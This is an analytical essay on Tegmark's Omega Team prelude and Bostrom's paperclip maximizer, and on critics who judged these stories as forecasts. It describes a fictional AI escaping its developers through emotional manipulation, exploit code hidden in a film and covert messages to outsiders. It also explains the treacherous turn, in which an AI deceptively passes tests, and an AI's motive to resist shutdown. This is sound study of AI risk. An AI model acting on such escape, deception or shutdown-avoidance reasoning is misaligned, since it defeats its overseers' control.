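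A weakness of the argument is that too many stories meet its standard. Writers can invent any number of catastrophes that nobody can show to be extremely unlikely, and Tegmark doesn't say how unlikely one must be before people can ignore it. People can't prepare for all of them, and a precaution against one may make another worse. For example, keeping AI research secret might stop criminals from copying it, but it would also help a group like the Omegas. So the argument works best for cheap precautions that would help in many scenarios. Tegmark asks for roughly that in chapter 1, where he says that a non-negligible risk is enough to justify a "modest investment" in safety research.

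His other purpose was to get people to think about which future they want. Interviewed for Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017), he said the interesting thing was to ask what people could do now to make the outcome as good as possible, not to "speculate about exactly what's going to happen". He asks students who come to him for career advice where they want to be in ten years, and would be upset if one replied that she might be in a cancer ward. He thought people were planning their common future much as that student would, since almost every film about it shows a dystopia.

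The prelude suits this purpose because its ending is hard to classify. Most voters feel that their lives are getting better, wars have become rare, and a small, unelected group secretly runs the world. In chapter 4, Tegmark asks readers whether they would like to see this happen or prevent it, and recommends the question for after-dinner conversation. In chapter 5, he describes 12 possible long-term outcomes, from a "libertarian utopia" to human extinction, and invites readers to record their preferences on a website.

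### The other versions of the story

In chapter 4 Tegmark changes the plot several times. In one version the chief executive has goals like Hitler's or Stalin's. He makes everyone wear a bracelet that uploads their location and conversations and injects a lethal toxin if they try to take it off. In another, armed federal agents, or people posing as them for a foreign power or a competitor, raid the company and seize Prometheus. Tegmark thinks it would be hard to hide such a large project from state surveillance "even today", which casts doubt on the secrecy the original plot depends on.

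In a third version, Prometheus escapes. Tegmark describes several ways it could do so:

- **Persuasion.** Prometheus works out that a team member called Steve has recently lost his wife. It simulates her on the screen and persuades him to connect her old laptop, then plants software on the laptop that breaks into other computers once he takes it home.
- **Hacking.** Prometheus hides an oversized piece of data in a film. When a customer with an outdated video player watches it, the data spills over into the part of memory that holds the player's own program and changes what the program does.
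- **Outside help.** A viewer called Fred notices a message spelled out by the first letters of the lines in a film's credits. He follows the clues, hoping for a prize, and ends up running a program that lets Prometheus out.

Once free, Prometheus sells the computer games the Omegas were afraid to sell, earns $250 million in the first week and takes over much faster than they would have. Tegmark also mentions a version in which the team releases it deliberately because they are confident it shares their goals.

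All these versions keep the fast takeoff, but Tegmark also considers what would happen if the rise to superintelligence took decades. Other companies would have time to catch up, and competition would push the price of online tasks down to almost nothing. The team's early fortune depends on no one else having such an AI. If competition cut its earnings from two dollars for each dollar of computer time to $1.05, its money would take about 14 eight-hour rounds, or nearly five days, to double. In practice, rivals might eliminate the profit. Tegmark writes that well-known researchers disagree about whether a fast takeoff or a single dominant power is likely. In a review, the economist Robin Hanson criticized the book's emphasis on a fast takeoff.

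These versions can't all come true, since Prometheus can't both stay under the Omegas' control and escape it. Tegmark would have contradicted himself within a single chapter if he had meant each one as a forecast.

### Predictions inside the fiction

Tegmark is more confident about how Prometheus would behave. He writes that it "will probably attempt to break out", even if the Omegas have given it the goal of helping humanity flourish. To explain why, he asks readers to imagine that a disease has killed everyone over five except them. A group of kindergartners has locked them in a cell and told them to help humanity flourish. The children won't let them out to demonstrate how to plant food, and can't read instructions. A prisoner who wanted to help would try to escape, because the children would do much better with an adult in charge. Prometheus would see the Omegas the same way.

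Bostrom applied the same instrumental reasoning to the paperclip maximizer, but here the AI has a good goal. Tegmark considers the objection that Prometheus would be loyal to the people who gave it the goal. He replies that many people understand why evolution gave them a desire for sex and use birth control anyway, because they follow the desire rather than the process that produced it.

The conclusion depends on Tegmark's assumption that Prometheus's goal is to help humanity as fast as possible. If Prometheus also cared about leaving important decisions to people, even when they decided slowly and badly, it would have a reason to stay confined. Developers might fail to give an AI such a goal, but the kindergarten example doesn't show that they would.

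Tegmark also considers it "highly likely that Prometheus would escape" given the Omegas' precautions, because even he and his readers can spot several glaring security flaws. One flaw is in the team's reasoning for making films. In the prelude, the Omegas "knew" that films wouldn't pose a risk of escape, but in chapter 4 Prometheus escapes by hiding code in one. Some of the prelude's confident statements are therefore only what the characters believe.

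In the prelude, the team keeps control of Prometheus for years, so its ending is unlikely if escape is highly likely. If "highly likely" means 90%, then even a real team that built such an AI and launched it with the same precautions would have at most a 10% chance of events going as they do in the prelude. The chance would be lower still if a government might discover the project or a rival might catch up. Anyone who treats the prelude as Tegmark's forecast has to explain why he thought its main plot would probably fail.

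Both claims about escape apply only if someone builds a superintelligence, gives it a certain kind of goal and confines it in a certain way. People could test them only in a similar situation or, more cautiously, by studying weaker systems.

Chapter 4 ends with a section called "What Will Actually Happen?" Tegmark answers that "we have no idea what will happen" if people succeed in building human-level AI. He says he included such a wide range of scenarios because, for each one, he knew at least one well-respected AI researcher who thought it a real possibility. Since one such researcher was enough, a scenario's inclusion is weak evidence of how likely Tegmark himself thought it was.

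He does say what the outcome would depend on. To discuss speed, he borrows two terms from Bostrom. *Optimization power* is roughly the amount of good work going into making an AI smarter, and *recalcitrance* is how hard it is to make progress. If I is the AI's intelligence, the idea can be written as

rate of increase of I = optimization power / recalcitrance

Once the AI does most of the work itself, optimization power grows along with I. If recalcitrance stays the same, the AI's intelligence keeps doubling at regular intervals, which Tegmark calls an *intelligence explosion*. But if improvements get harder to find, so that recalcitrance rises as fast as I, progress continues at a steady pace and there is no explosion. Tegmark thinks it "overwhelmingly likely" that optimization power would grow rapidly, but says recalcitrance could go either way.

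The time between doublings depends partly on whether the AI can improve by rewriting its software, which might take hours, or needs new hardware, which might take months or years. Tegmark notes that he gave the Omegas far more computing power than good software would have needed, and a copy of much of the web for Prometheus to learn from as it became smarter, so it could improve many times over without waiting for more hardware or data. He also writes that if human-level work by an AI cost $1 million an hour, the company would keep paying people to improve it, and the explosion would begin only after the AI had become much cheaper than human programmers.

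The table lists the main claims that Tegmark makes in his own voice about what would follow.

| Claim in *Life 3.0* | Condition | Tegmark's confidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will build human-level AI | None | "Absolutely no guarantee", but impossible to dismiss | None of his own |
| Optimization power will grow rapidly | AI passes human level | "Overwhelmingly likely" | None |
| One power will control the world | A rapid intelligence explosion | "Likely" | None |
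| A group of people will take over the world | They control an intelligence explosion | They "may be able to" | "A matter of years" after it |
| Prometheus will try to escape | The Omegas confine it and give it a goal it could reach faster if free | "Probably" | None |
| Prometheus will escape | The Omegas take the precautions in the prelude | "Highly likely" | None |

Tegmark comes closest to giving a date when he reports other people's guesses from a conference poll. Their median guess for the arrival of human-level AI was 2055, and it had moved to 2047 at a follow-up conference two years later.

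Tegmark ends by arguing that people should ask what *should* happen, rather than what will happen, because they would be building the AI themselves. Asking what will happen would make sense, he writes, if a more advanced alien civilization were approaching, because people could do little about it. This is a good reason not to treat the future as fixed, but a writer still has to be right about what would follow from a given choice. For example, if people ever build something like Prometheus and it shows no sign of trying to escape, that will count against him.

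### The story on its own

On September 25, 2017, about a month after the book came out, Nautilus published the prelude by itself, under the subtitle "How AI might take over the world." The magazine did not include the request in chapter 4 to take the story with a grain of salt, the alternative versions, or Tegmark's opinion that Prometheus would probably escape. It kept the footnote's asterisk but left out the note, which stated that most researchers thought human-level AI was at least decades away. Penguin's online excerpt from Tegmark (2017) also marks the footnote without printing it.

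The Nautilus version labels the Omega Team's story as fiction more clearly than the book does. In the book, Tegmark introduces the tale of humanity's real future as one "that's not yet written". The note at the end of the Nautilus version calls that tale "not fictional and not yet written", which makes it plain that the Omega story is fiction. The note also keeps his questions about whether something like the Omega story could happen and whether readers would want it to. But readers of the magazine would have no way of knowing that Tegmark thought the Omegas would probably lose control of their AI.

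## Critics who judged the stories as predictions

Someone who says that Bostrom was wrong about the paperclip maximizer might mean that he made a disaster sound more likely than his evidence allowed, or that his argument has a false premise. Most of the well-known critics raise one of these objections, and either could be fair even to a story that its author never meant as a forecast. A critic who meant that Bostrom expected paperclip factories and none appeared would plainly be misreading him, because he never forecast any.

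### One small team with a secret method

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed *Life 3.0* in 2017 under the title *Tegmark's Book of Foom*. "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise to superintelligence by redesigning its own software. Hanson called the Omega Team story "fictional" and quoted Tegmark's warning that experts disagree about whether a fast takeoff is likely, but he still read the plot as showing how Tegmark thinks AI works.

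Hanson wrote that Tegmark "apparently believes" there is a simple, general kind of software that nobody has yet discovered. On this view, a computer running it could quickly become more intelligent in an abstract sense, without first getting better at particular tasks, and would then need only modest data and hardware to master any task it chose. As evidence, Hanson quoted Tegmark's suspicion that there are simpler ways to build a thinking machine than the one evolution found. But in that passage Tegmark is explaining why he doubts that the first human-level AI will copy a human brain, and a design simpler than a brain could still take thousands of people decades to find.

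Hanson's best argument is historical. Technology has mostly improved gradually, and leading teams have usually been only a little ahead of their rivals. People also mostly learn specific things, rather than becoming generally intelligent first and picking up skills afterwards. A month after a lecture, many students struggle with an exam question that differs slightly from what they heard. The closest precedent he could think of for a sudden general ability was when humans first learned to talk, reason and copy one another, but they still took roughly a million years to take over the planet.

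To explain why one small team would find a general method, keep it secret and outrun everyone, Tegmark argues that nobody else would have time to catch up if the team's AI improved fast enough. Hanson accepts this, but replies that it "says little about how likely is that premise".

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the premise. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leading team, six months behind, and that an AI's capability doubles every D months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

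2^(6/D)

If capability doubles once a year, a six-month lead is a factor of about 1.4, which a rival might well overcome. If it doubles every month, the factor is 64. If it doubles every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, a factor of about 67 million, which can be unbeatable. Tegmark assumes the fast case from the start of his plot. AI has since improved over years, with several companies close together, which is nearer to what Hanson expected. However, AI has only recently begun to do much of the work of improving AI.

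His summary makes the plot look weaker than it is. He says Prometheus takes over the world within "the next few months", but in Tegmark's version it takes years. He also says that Prometheus lacks vast amounts of hardware, but Tegmark deliberately gave the team more computing power than good software would need. More seriously, he leaves out a condition when he gives the book's conclusion as "we probably face extinction" unless people quickly solve ethics, computer security and other problems. In the sentence he had quoted, Tegmark wrote that the result would probably not include humans if people *cede control* to a superintelligence before answering such questions.

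Even so, Hanson is right that Tegmark argues too little for his premises. A reader might expect a 350-page book to make a detailed case that future AI will break with the history of other technologies, but Tegmark mostly offers a long trend toward cooperation over larger distances, a guess that several superintelligences would merge or fight until one remained, and advice to be humble about what can't happen. Hanson points out that people have extended their cooperation slowly, so the trend hardly implies that a single AI will quickly take over. Tegmark could answer that he was recommending precautions, so he only had to show that a takeover was not extremely unlikely. Hanson's historical argument makes a takeover less likely, but it is hard to see how it could make the probability negligible.

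Tegmark and Hanson also disagree about the downsides of caution. Tegmark writes that people learned fire safety by having fires, but can't learn this way from a technology whose first accident might outweigh all its benefits. This is why, he argues, society spends more on the safety of nuclear reactors than on that of mousetraps. Hanson thinks nuclear power is a particularly bad example, since excessive regulation has arguably killed it. If he is right, people can lose a valuable technology by guarding too heavily against a small risk, so the size of the risk matters a great deal.

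An essay on *Life 3.0* in New Left Review is harsher. The reviewer understood the prelude's purpose, writing that the book invites readers to "weigh up the plausibility" of the tale, but complains that Tegmark ignores the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence and treats the laws of physics as the only limit. For example, Tegmark relies on Alan Turing's thesis that any computer above a certain minimum can simulate any other, given infinite time and memory. The reviewer says that no AI researcher would dispute this, but that many would doubt a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything. That doubt now looks much weaker, since language models have learned a great deal from text. The more general point still holds, because proving that some machine could do a task doesn't show how to build it or how long that would take.

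The reviewer also compares Tegmark's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence is reason enough to believe, because the reward would be infinite. The comparison is only partly fair, because Tegmark did treat the probability as relevant. But he didn't say how unlikely a risk must be before it can be ignored, so a reader can't tell at what point his reasoning stops being prudent and becomes a version of the wager.

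### Whether the paperclip story refutes itself

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known objection to the paperclip story in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from the book, includes the main passage. Pinker describes an AI that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, one that turns the reachable universe into paperclips, and one that covers the galaxy with tiny smiley faces because it learned about happiness from photographs.

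Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they depend on two premises that he finds absurd. The first is that people would be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that the AI would be brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet so stupid that it would wreak havoc by misunderstanding what people wanted. He argues that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, and that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy.

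He writes that the scenarios "supposedly illustrate" a threat, so he is judging them as illustrations rather than forecasts, and he argues that they make no sense.

Bostrom had answered the part about misunderstanding four years earlier, in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes his reply to the objection that such a smart AI would know what people meant. The AI will know, but its goal is to make them smile, which is a different goal from doing what they meant. Bostrom writes, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant".

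Suppose an AI can choose between a plan that yields 1,000 paperclips and delights its owner, and one that yields a million paperclips and horrifies its owner. The AI predicts both outcomes perfectly. If its only goal is paperclips, it chooses the second plan. Knowing that the owner will be horrified is useful to it mainly because a horrified owner would try to switch it off. It would choose the first plan for the owner's sake only if its goal gave some weight to what the owner wants.

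Pinker himself supplies the main premise of this reply. Earlier in the Popular Science extract, he warns against confusing intelligence with motivation: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He uses this to argue that a clever machine need not want power, but the same reasoning implies that it need not want to do what people meant. He also says that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", but an AI that cares only about paperclips has no conflicting goals.

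Pinker's point about testing is stronger, because the difference between knowing and caring does not answer it. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he again argued that engineers develop technology in small steps, test it and learn from accidents. He reported that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by more than 95% from their 20th-century highs. Bostrom's answer is what he calls the *treacherous turn*, in which a weak AI with a bad goal would cooperate, and so pass its tests, until it was strong enough to win. Learning from accidents also works only if the worst accident leaves engineers able to act on what they learned.

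In the same essay, Pinker comes closer to treating stories as failed predictions. He writes that events repeatedly refute the dark predictions of "tech prophecy", and he offers 1984 and 2001 as "good reminders". These are the years in the titles of George Orwell's novel and Stanley Kubrick's film, so he is judging two works of fiction by whether what they depict had happened by those years. He doesn't do this to the paperclip maximizer, which has no date. He does complain that people play out disaster scenarios in general in the "probability-free zone of our imaginations", and the paperclip story has no probability attached.

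In a dispute over the book the same year, Pinker called the threat from AI "completely hypothetical" (*A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, 2019). That is true of any thought experiment. His critic, Phil Torres, had objected that Pinker counted the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the unworried, although Russell has warned about badly designed AI and the paperclip case. Pinker replied that Russell had also written, in the same article, that "there are reasons for optimism". Russell's warning and his optimism are compatible, because a person can think that a problem is real and that people will probably solve it.

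*AI and the paperclip problem* (2023), a blog's repost of a June 2018 column from the economics site VoxEU, gives a different argument that the story defeats itself. According to the column, the paperclip AI would have to create another AI that was good at acquiring power to stop people from switching it off. But the new AI could gain power over its creator as well as over people, so the paperclip AI would see the danger and not create it.

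Whether the AI would hold back from building a helper depends on the odds. Suppose it expects to make a million paperclips if it does nothing, a trillion if it builds a helper that stays loyal, and none if the helper betrays it. An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips should build the helper if the chance of loyalty is better than one in a million. So the argument works only if betrayal is almost certain or the AI has little to gain. It also assumes that the AI can't improve its own ability to acquire power, which would avoid the risk of a disloyal helper.

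### The objection after GPT-4

When Pinker wrote, no AI could follow everyday instructions well enough to show whether it would take them too literally, but by 2023 OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could. That year, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 was evidence against a long-held view of Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

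Barnett's argument is more careful than Pinker's. He granted that nobody at MIRI had thought a superintelligence would fail to understand people. But he said they had expected it to be hard to write an explicit function that ranked outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and hard to make an AI care about maximizing it. He thought GPT-4 had gone a long way toward providing the function, since anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good or bad and usually get a sensible answer, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about the answer.

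Much of Barnett's evidence comes from stories. In one of Yudkowsky's, a person wishes for their mother to be farther from the center of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in a 2017 talk. Mickey Mouse sets a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps going until the room floods. "As fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic", Soares said. He was describing how a real system would behave if somebody programmed it that way, so a critic may reasonably ask whether developers do. Barnett also made his own forecast, saying he did not expect AI in the near future to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron. He offered to consider bets with people who doubted that AI would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as humans do.

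Yudkowsky replied in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of, and that the hard part was shaping what it prefers. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers would have to get a complicated target into the AI's preferences by methods that are shaky even for simple ones. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim Barnett had explicitly said he was not making.

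Another reader suggested what each side might mean. If human values are complicated, a program that spells them out must be very long, and developers are unlikely to find it by luck. With GPT-4 the program can be short, because it only has to call the model and ask what is good. Barnett called this summary reasonably accurate. Someone then objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short program, and that nobody thinks it helps with alignment. Others found this a poor comparison, because a stranger on the phone would be slow and would know little about the decision, whereas a language model inside the system could follow its reasoning and judge each step.

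Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows why both sides could look at the same model and draw different conclusions. Suppose a reader in 2015 was 80% sure that nobody would find a good way to specify human values before superintelligence. Suppose also that a model as sensible as GPT-4 had a 10% chance of appearing by 2023 if that was true and a 60% chance if it was false. After seeing GPT-4, the reader should be

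(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.4

or 40% sure, a large change. Now take the claim that a superintelligence would not *care* about human values, and again start at 80%. If GPT-4's good answers were equally likely whether or not this claim is true, the two chances cancel and the reader should stay at 80%. Yudkowsky's position is close to this. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, thinks the answers are evidence about caring too, because the idea that GPT-4 only fakes its ethics seems to him less plausible than the idea that its training worked. He adds that this does not immediately imply that smarter-than-human AI will be easy to align.

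A model that judges about as well as an average person might also not be good enough. Suppose it rates 99.9% of plans correctly. Among a million plans, it gets 1,000 wrong. If it rates one harmful plan above every good one, an AI searching for the highest rating will choose that plan. Barnett accepted in the comments that pushing a human-level specification to extremes might cause strange failures of this kind. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger similarly argued that the same AI might be safe as a chatbot and dangerous as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit a small difference between its values and ours.

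Barnett's criticism was strongest on timing, because Yudkowsky had expected events to happen in an order that turned out to be wrong. In 2010, a commenter suggested that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Rob Bensinger, another of Yudkowsky's colleagues, later conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted AI as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

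This affects Bostrom's answer to the objection about misunderstanding. His AI understands what people meant, but by then it is a superintelligence that already has another goal and protects it. If AI understands people long before it is powerful, developers may be able to use that understanding when they choose its goal. Bensinger doubted that this solved a major part of the problem and asked how, concretely, good language skills would help. One commenter suggested making AI systems reason in text that people can read. Bensinger noted that MIRI had already been interested in such research, and he thought it might help a little without solving the problem.

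### Whether anyone would put it in charge

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the point about testing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity did, and people and organizations to stay in control of it. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

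Their objection to the paperclip story is that companies don't let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones. They imagine a robot asked to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it took the request literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with more important decisions.

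This is a good argument against the popular version of the story, in which an AI is too literal-minded to see what people want. It is weaker against an AI that understands what people want but has different goals, because that AI would hide them by obeying traffic laws and paying for the paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after releasing a system, with AI helping to detect it. Whether that will be enough depends on how well the detection works against systems more capable than the people checking them.

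Unlike the storytellers, Narayanan and Kapoor set out to make testable predictions. They describe what they "view as the median outcome", but don't attach probabilities to it. A median is the middle of a range, so half the probability is on the worse side. Someone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe could accept their median outcome and still want precautions against the paperclip maximizer.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply, disputes their view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. According to the reply, they infer too quickly from AI's gradual effects that AI is like earlier technologies, when the effects may be gradual only "at first". Hanson and Tegmark had much the same disagreement in 2017. The historical record supports expecting gradual change, and the question is whether self-improving machines are a good enough reason to expect something else.

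### From possible to likely

Suppose a critic grants that the paperclip maximizer is coherent and that someone could build it. How worried should anyone be? The AI developer Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review essay that shares its title with Bostrom's book, thought that Bostrom's arguments could not settle this. Goertzel was no skeptic about AI's potential. He expected human-level AI within one or two decades and was trying to build it himself in a project named OpenCog. (Three years later, Pinker wrote that as far as he knew there were no such projects.)

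Goertzel accepts that almost any goal could in principle go with almost any level of intelligence, but he asks which goals real AI systems are likely to have. In principle, he writes, the laws of thermodynamics also allow a person's head to rearrange itself into a robotic three-headed chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. He argues that AI systems will not be a random selection from all possible minds, because developers will build and teach them.

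The distinction is easy to write down. If d stands for a possible design, the overall chance of disaster is a sum over all designs:

P(disaster) = Σ P(people build d) × P(disaster if they build d)

Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs, of which 990 would lead to disaster and ten would be safe. If people chose at random, the chance of disaster would be 99%. If their methods led them to a safe design 95% of the time, it would be 5%. A thought experiment about one dangerous design shows that at least one of the 990 exists. Even if we could prove that all 990 exist, we would still need to know how people choose to estimate the chance of disaster.

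Goertzel also says that Bostrom moves "time and time again" from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. For instance, one chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", but Goertzel thinks it shows only that nobody can rule doom out. In a passage on fast takeoff, Bostrom writes that people will notice nothing unusual before "the game is already lost", which assumes that the AI will be hostile. Goertzel admits that Bostrom never says outright in the book that ordinary research would probably produce an AI that kills everyone. He hears this as an undertone, so another reader could disagree in good faith. But people could easily take Bostrom's 2014 remark about the danger of "most final goals" as a statement about probability.

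Hedged claims are also hard to judge as predictions. Bostrom writes that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would pursue aims such as acquiring resources. Goertzel asks whether that means 90% of them, 10% or 0.01%, and says nobody knows enough to give even a rough number. He doesn't give a number either when he says he thinks the odds of advanced AI killing everyone are "not that high", which he calls his own subjective estimate.

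Ben Garfinkel made a similar argument from inside the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded. In his EA Global talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), he examined the case for working on AI risk before an audience of effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Only about 5% of the grants from the largest funder in the field went to AI risk at the time, but prominent advisers were already recommending careers in it, and people were making decisions about their lives based partly on these arguments.

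He went further in a long interview that the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours released in 2020. According to the summary on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he thinks most arguments that an AI accident could end humanity rely on "toy thought experiments" and on fuzzy concepts such as intelligence, goals and optimization power. Optimization power is a term in Bostrom's formula for the speed of an intelligence explosion, which Tegmark borrowed. Nobody has a unit for it, so nobody can use the formula with real numbers to calculate a date, even though the formula looks precise.

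A toy thought experiment makes its logic clear by leaving out nearly everything about how people build AI, including the details that determine whether the outcome is likely. The paperclip story has no rival systems, no earlier versions with smaller faults and no customers who complain. Perhaps none of these would prevent the disaster, but readers can't tell that from a story without them. Researchers also have no record of misaligned superintelligences to check such predictions against, whereas climate scientists can check their models against past changes in temperature.

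Garfinkel did not conclude that the risk was negligible. He found some newer arguments plausible, though fragile and hard to evaluate because nobody had yet set them out at length. He also thought that very few skeptical experts had explained point by point where the classic arguments went wrong. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he told readers that he had recorded the interview about a year earlier, so his views may have changed by the time people heard it.

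Defenders of the stories can accept most of this. If a thought experiment shows that a capable AI could have a terrible goal, other evidence, such as how training shapes a system's goals, can help show how likely that is. Garfinkel's criticism applies to people who infer a high probability from the thought experiment alone.

### Recent verdicts on the paperclips

The critics who come closest to calling the paperclip maximizer a failed prediction don't quite do so. About a year after his essay, Barnett restated its main idea in a comment. He wrote that around 2015 many people on LessWrong believed developers would give an AI a specific goal, such as "make as many paperclips as you can", and that it would pursue this goal rigidly to the extreme. He thought this was a poor match for current language models, which usually do what the user meant, though models still sometimes exploit flaws in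 the tests that developers set them. The concern was therefore "misguided", he wrote, "at least in this specific sense". He called the paperclip case a hypothetical scenario and judged only the belief about how people would build AI and how it would behave.

In *Varieties of Doom*, John David Pressman (2025) "sincerely" doubts that the first AI systems with general human-level ability will be paperclip maximizers. This is his own forecast, not a verdict on Bostrom's. One of his reasons is that different AI models increasingly seem to learn similar ways of representing the world, which counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a vast range of alien minds.

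Yet Pressman still considers the paperclip maximizer "theoretically and rigorously imaginable", because two systems can share a picture of the world but have different goals. He imagines developers combining a language model with a program that searches many steps ahead for actions that achieve a goal. The language model might be kind because it learned from kind examples. But the further ahead the program searches, the more it exploits accidental features of how developers described the goal, and it may steer the language model into unkind actions to do so. Pressman uses Dennett's term "an intuition pump" to describe the vast range of possible minds, an idea that helps readers notice that such a program could have almost any goal.

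Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the opposite complaint, that the stories can't be proved wrong, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of Mechanize, the AI company they founded. They were answering critics who say their work will destroy the world, and they object that there is no standard argument to respond to. If the stories are unfalsifiable, they can't also be failed predictions. Barnett can hold both positions because they concern different claims. Language models show whether today's AI does what people mean, but nobody can yet observe what a superintelligence would want.

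One reader objected that Barnett and colleagues were accepting only empirical evidence, a demand Yudkowsky had anticipated years earlier. The objection is reasonable for the parts of the paperclip story that concern what is possible, because a critic could refute those today by finding a contradiction in them, as Pinker tried to do, without waiting for anyone to build the machine.

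## Readers who say the stories are coming true

In *AGI achieved internally*, the AI consultant Alan D. Thompson (2023) reprinted most of the Omega Team story on his website and added notes that link it to real events. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.) Buttons at the top let readers replace the Omegas and Prometheus with OpenAI and GPT-7, or with Google DeepMind and Gemini 5. The companies have released neither model. Thompson last updated the page in November 2025, but the events in his notes all date from 2023 or earlier.

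Thompson calls the two laboratories "very real", in contrast to the fictional Omegas, and mostly leaves readers to notice the resemblances themselves. He doesn't say that Tegmark predicted the future or that events will follow the plot.

Changing the names attributes invented acts to a real company. In Tegmark's version, an imaginary team secretly opens thousands of accounts under invented names. One click changes the team to OpenAI, although Thompson offers no evidence that OpenAI ever did this. The plot also reads equally well with either laboratory's name, but they can't both end up as the only power on Earth. So the fact that a company's name fits the plot is no evidence that the company will do what the Omegas do.

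### What the notes match

Thompson's closest matches are products. He notes, beside the scene where the Omegas watch Prometheus's first film, that Microsoft generated an entire episode of *The Flintstones* in March 2023 and that Fable Studios did the same for *South Park* in July. The Omegas soon offer their shows in all the major languages, and he links this to an AI dubbing service that ElevenLabs launched that October. Prometheus also writes courses to suit each student, which Thompson compares with Khan Academy, an online education nonprofit that began using GPT-4 for tailored lessons in March 2023.

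Even these matches are partial. ElevenLabs launched a service that dubs voices, but in the story an Italian-speaking character's lips and hand gestures look Italian too.

The Omegas make their first money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but Thompson notes that the site involved in testing GPT-4 was a competitor, TaskRabbit. The AI's role also differs. Prometheus's programs pose as workers and earn money, whereas GPT-4 was on the customer's side, asking a human worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

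Thompson also notes that many models in 2023, including GPT-4, had access to the web, which Prometheus lacks. This is a large difference, since the Omegas' fear that it will escape shapes much of the plot. Real companies also sold their models to the public.

A third difference is the order of events. On the Sunday after its launch, Prometheus is brilliant at designing AI systems but still bad at making films, and it has to learn other skills one by one. Thompson says GPT-4 was general, "not narrow". It could write a poem, explain a contract and fix a short program long before any AI could redesign itself over a weekend.

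Some of the comparisons are very loose. In the story, Prometheus secretly directs the world's research. It writes reports on new physical effects, and scientists study them in the belief that colleagues wrote them. In a note on this passage, Thompson cites the GPT-4 paper's open acknowledgment that the model helped with formatting, summarizing and copyediting.

About two-thirds of the notes come before the Omegas' companies start to spread new technologies. The plot then turns to hidden ownership, news channels that sway voters and an alliance that replaces governments. Thompson names no real event that matches any of these. He does have a note on the story's treatment of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which refers to a proposal in a 2021 article by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the story, support for basic income collapses because the Omegas' community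 projects make it unnecessary.

### Ten elements of the plot

Thompson didn't keep a tally, but a reader could make one by listing elements of the plot and checking each against the news, of which there was much more by December 2026.

Fable Studios, which made the *South Park* episode, has since made a feature film in which every image came from generative AI, and it opened in a Los Angeles theater on December 4, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). About 31 people worked on the film, whereas Prometheus makes its first film in less than a day without human guidance.

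In the story, AI-made series overtake Netflix within two months, but real audiences have been harder to win over. Lang (2026) reports in *China’s First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office* that Bona Film Group's *Sanxingdui: Future Past* struggled to attract attention that October. The A.V. Club's *China's first fully AI movie fails to generate an audience* (2026) reports that it "tanked". One flop is weak evidence about AI films in general, but no AI-made channel has come close to overtaking Netflix.

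The money has arrived, though from a different business. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Spread over 92 days, that is about $185 million a day, well above the $100 million a day that the Omegas reach in three months. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion. Revenue therefore grew by a factor of

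17 / 1.4 ≈ 12

in a year, which means that it doubled about every 100 days. The Omegas' revenue doubles about every 18 days. By this measure, one of the fastest-growing companies in the world is still growing more than five times as slowly as the one in the story.

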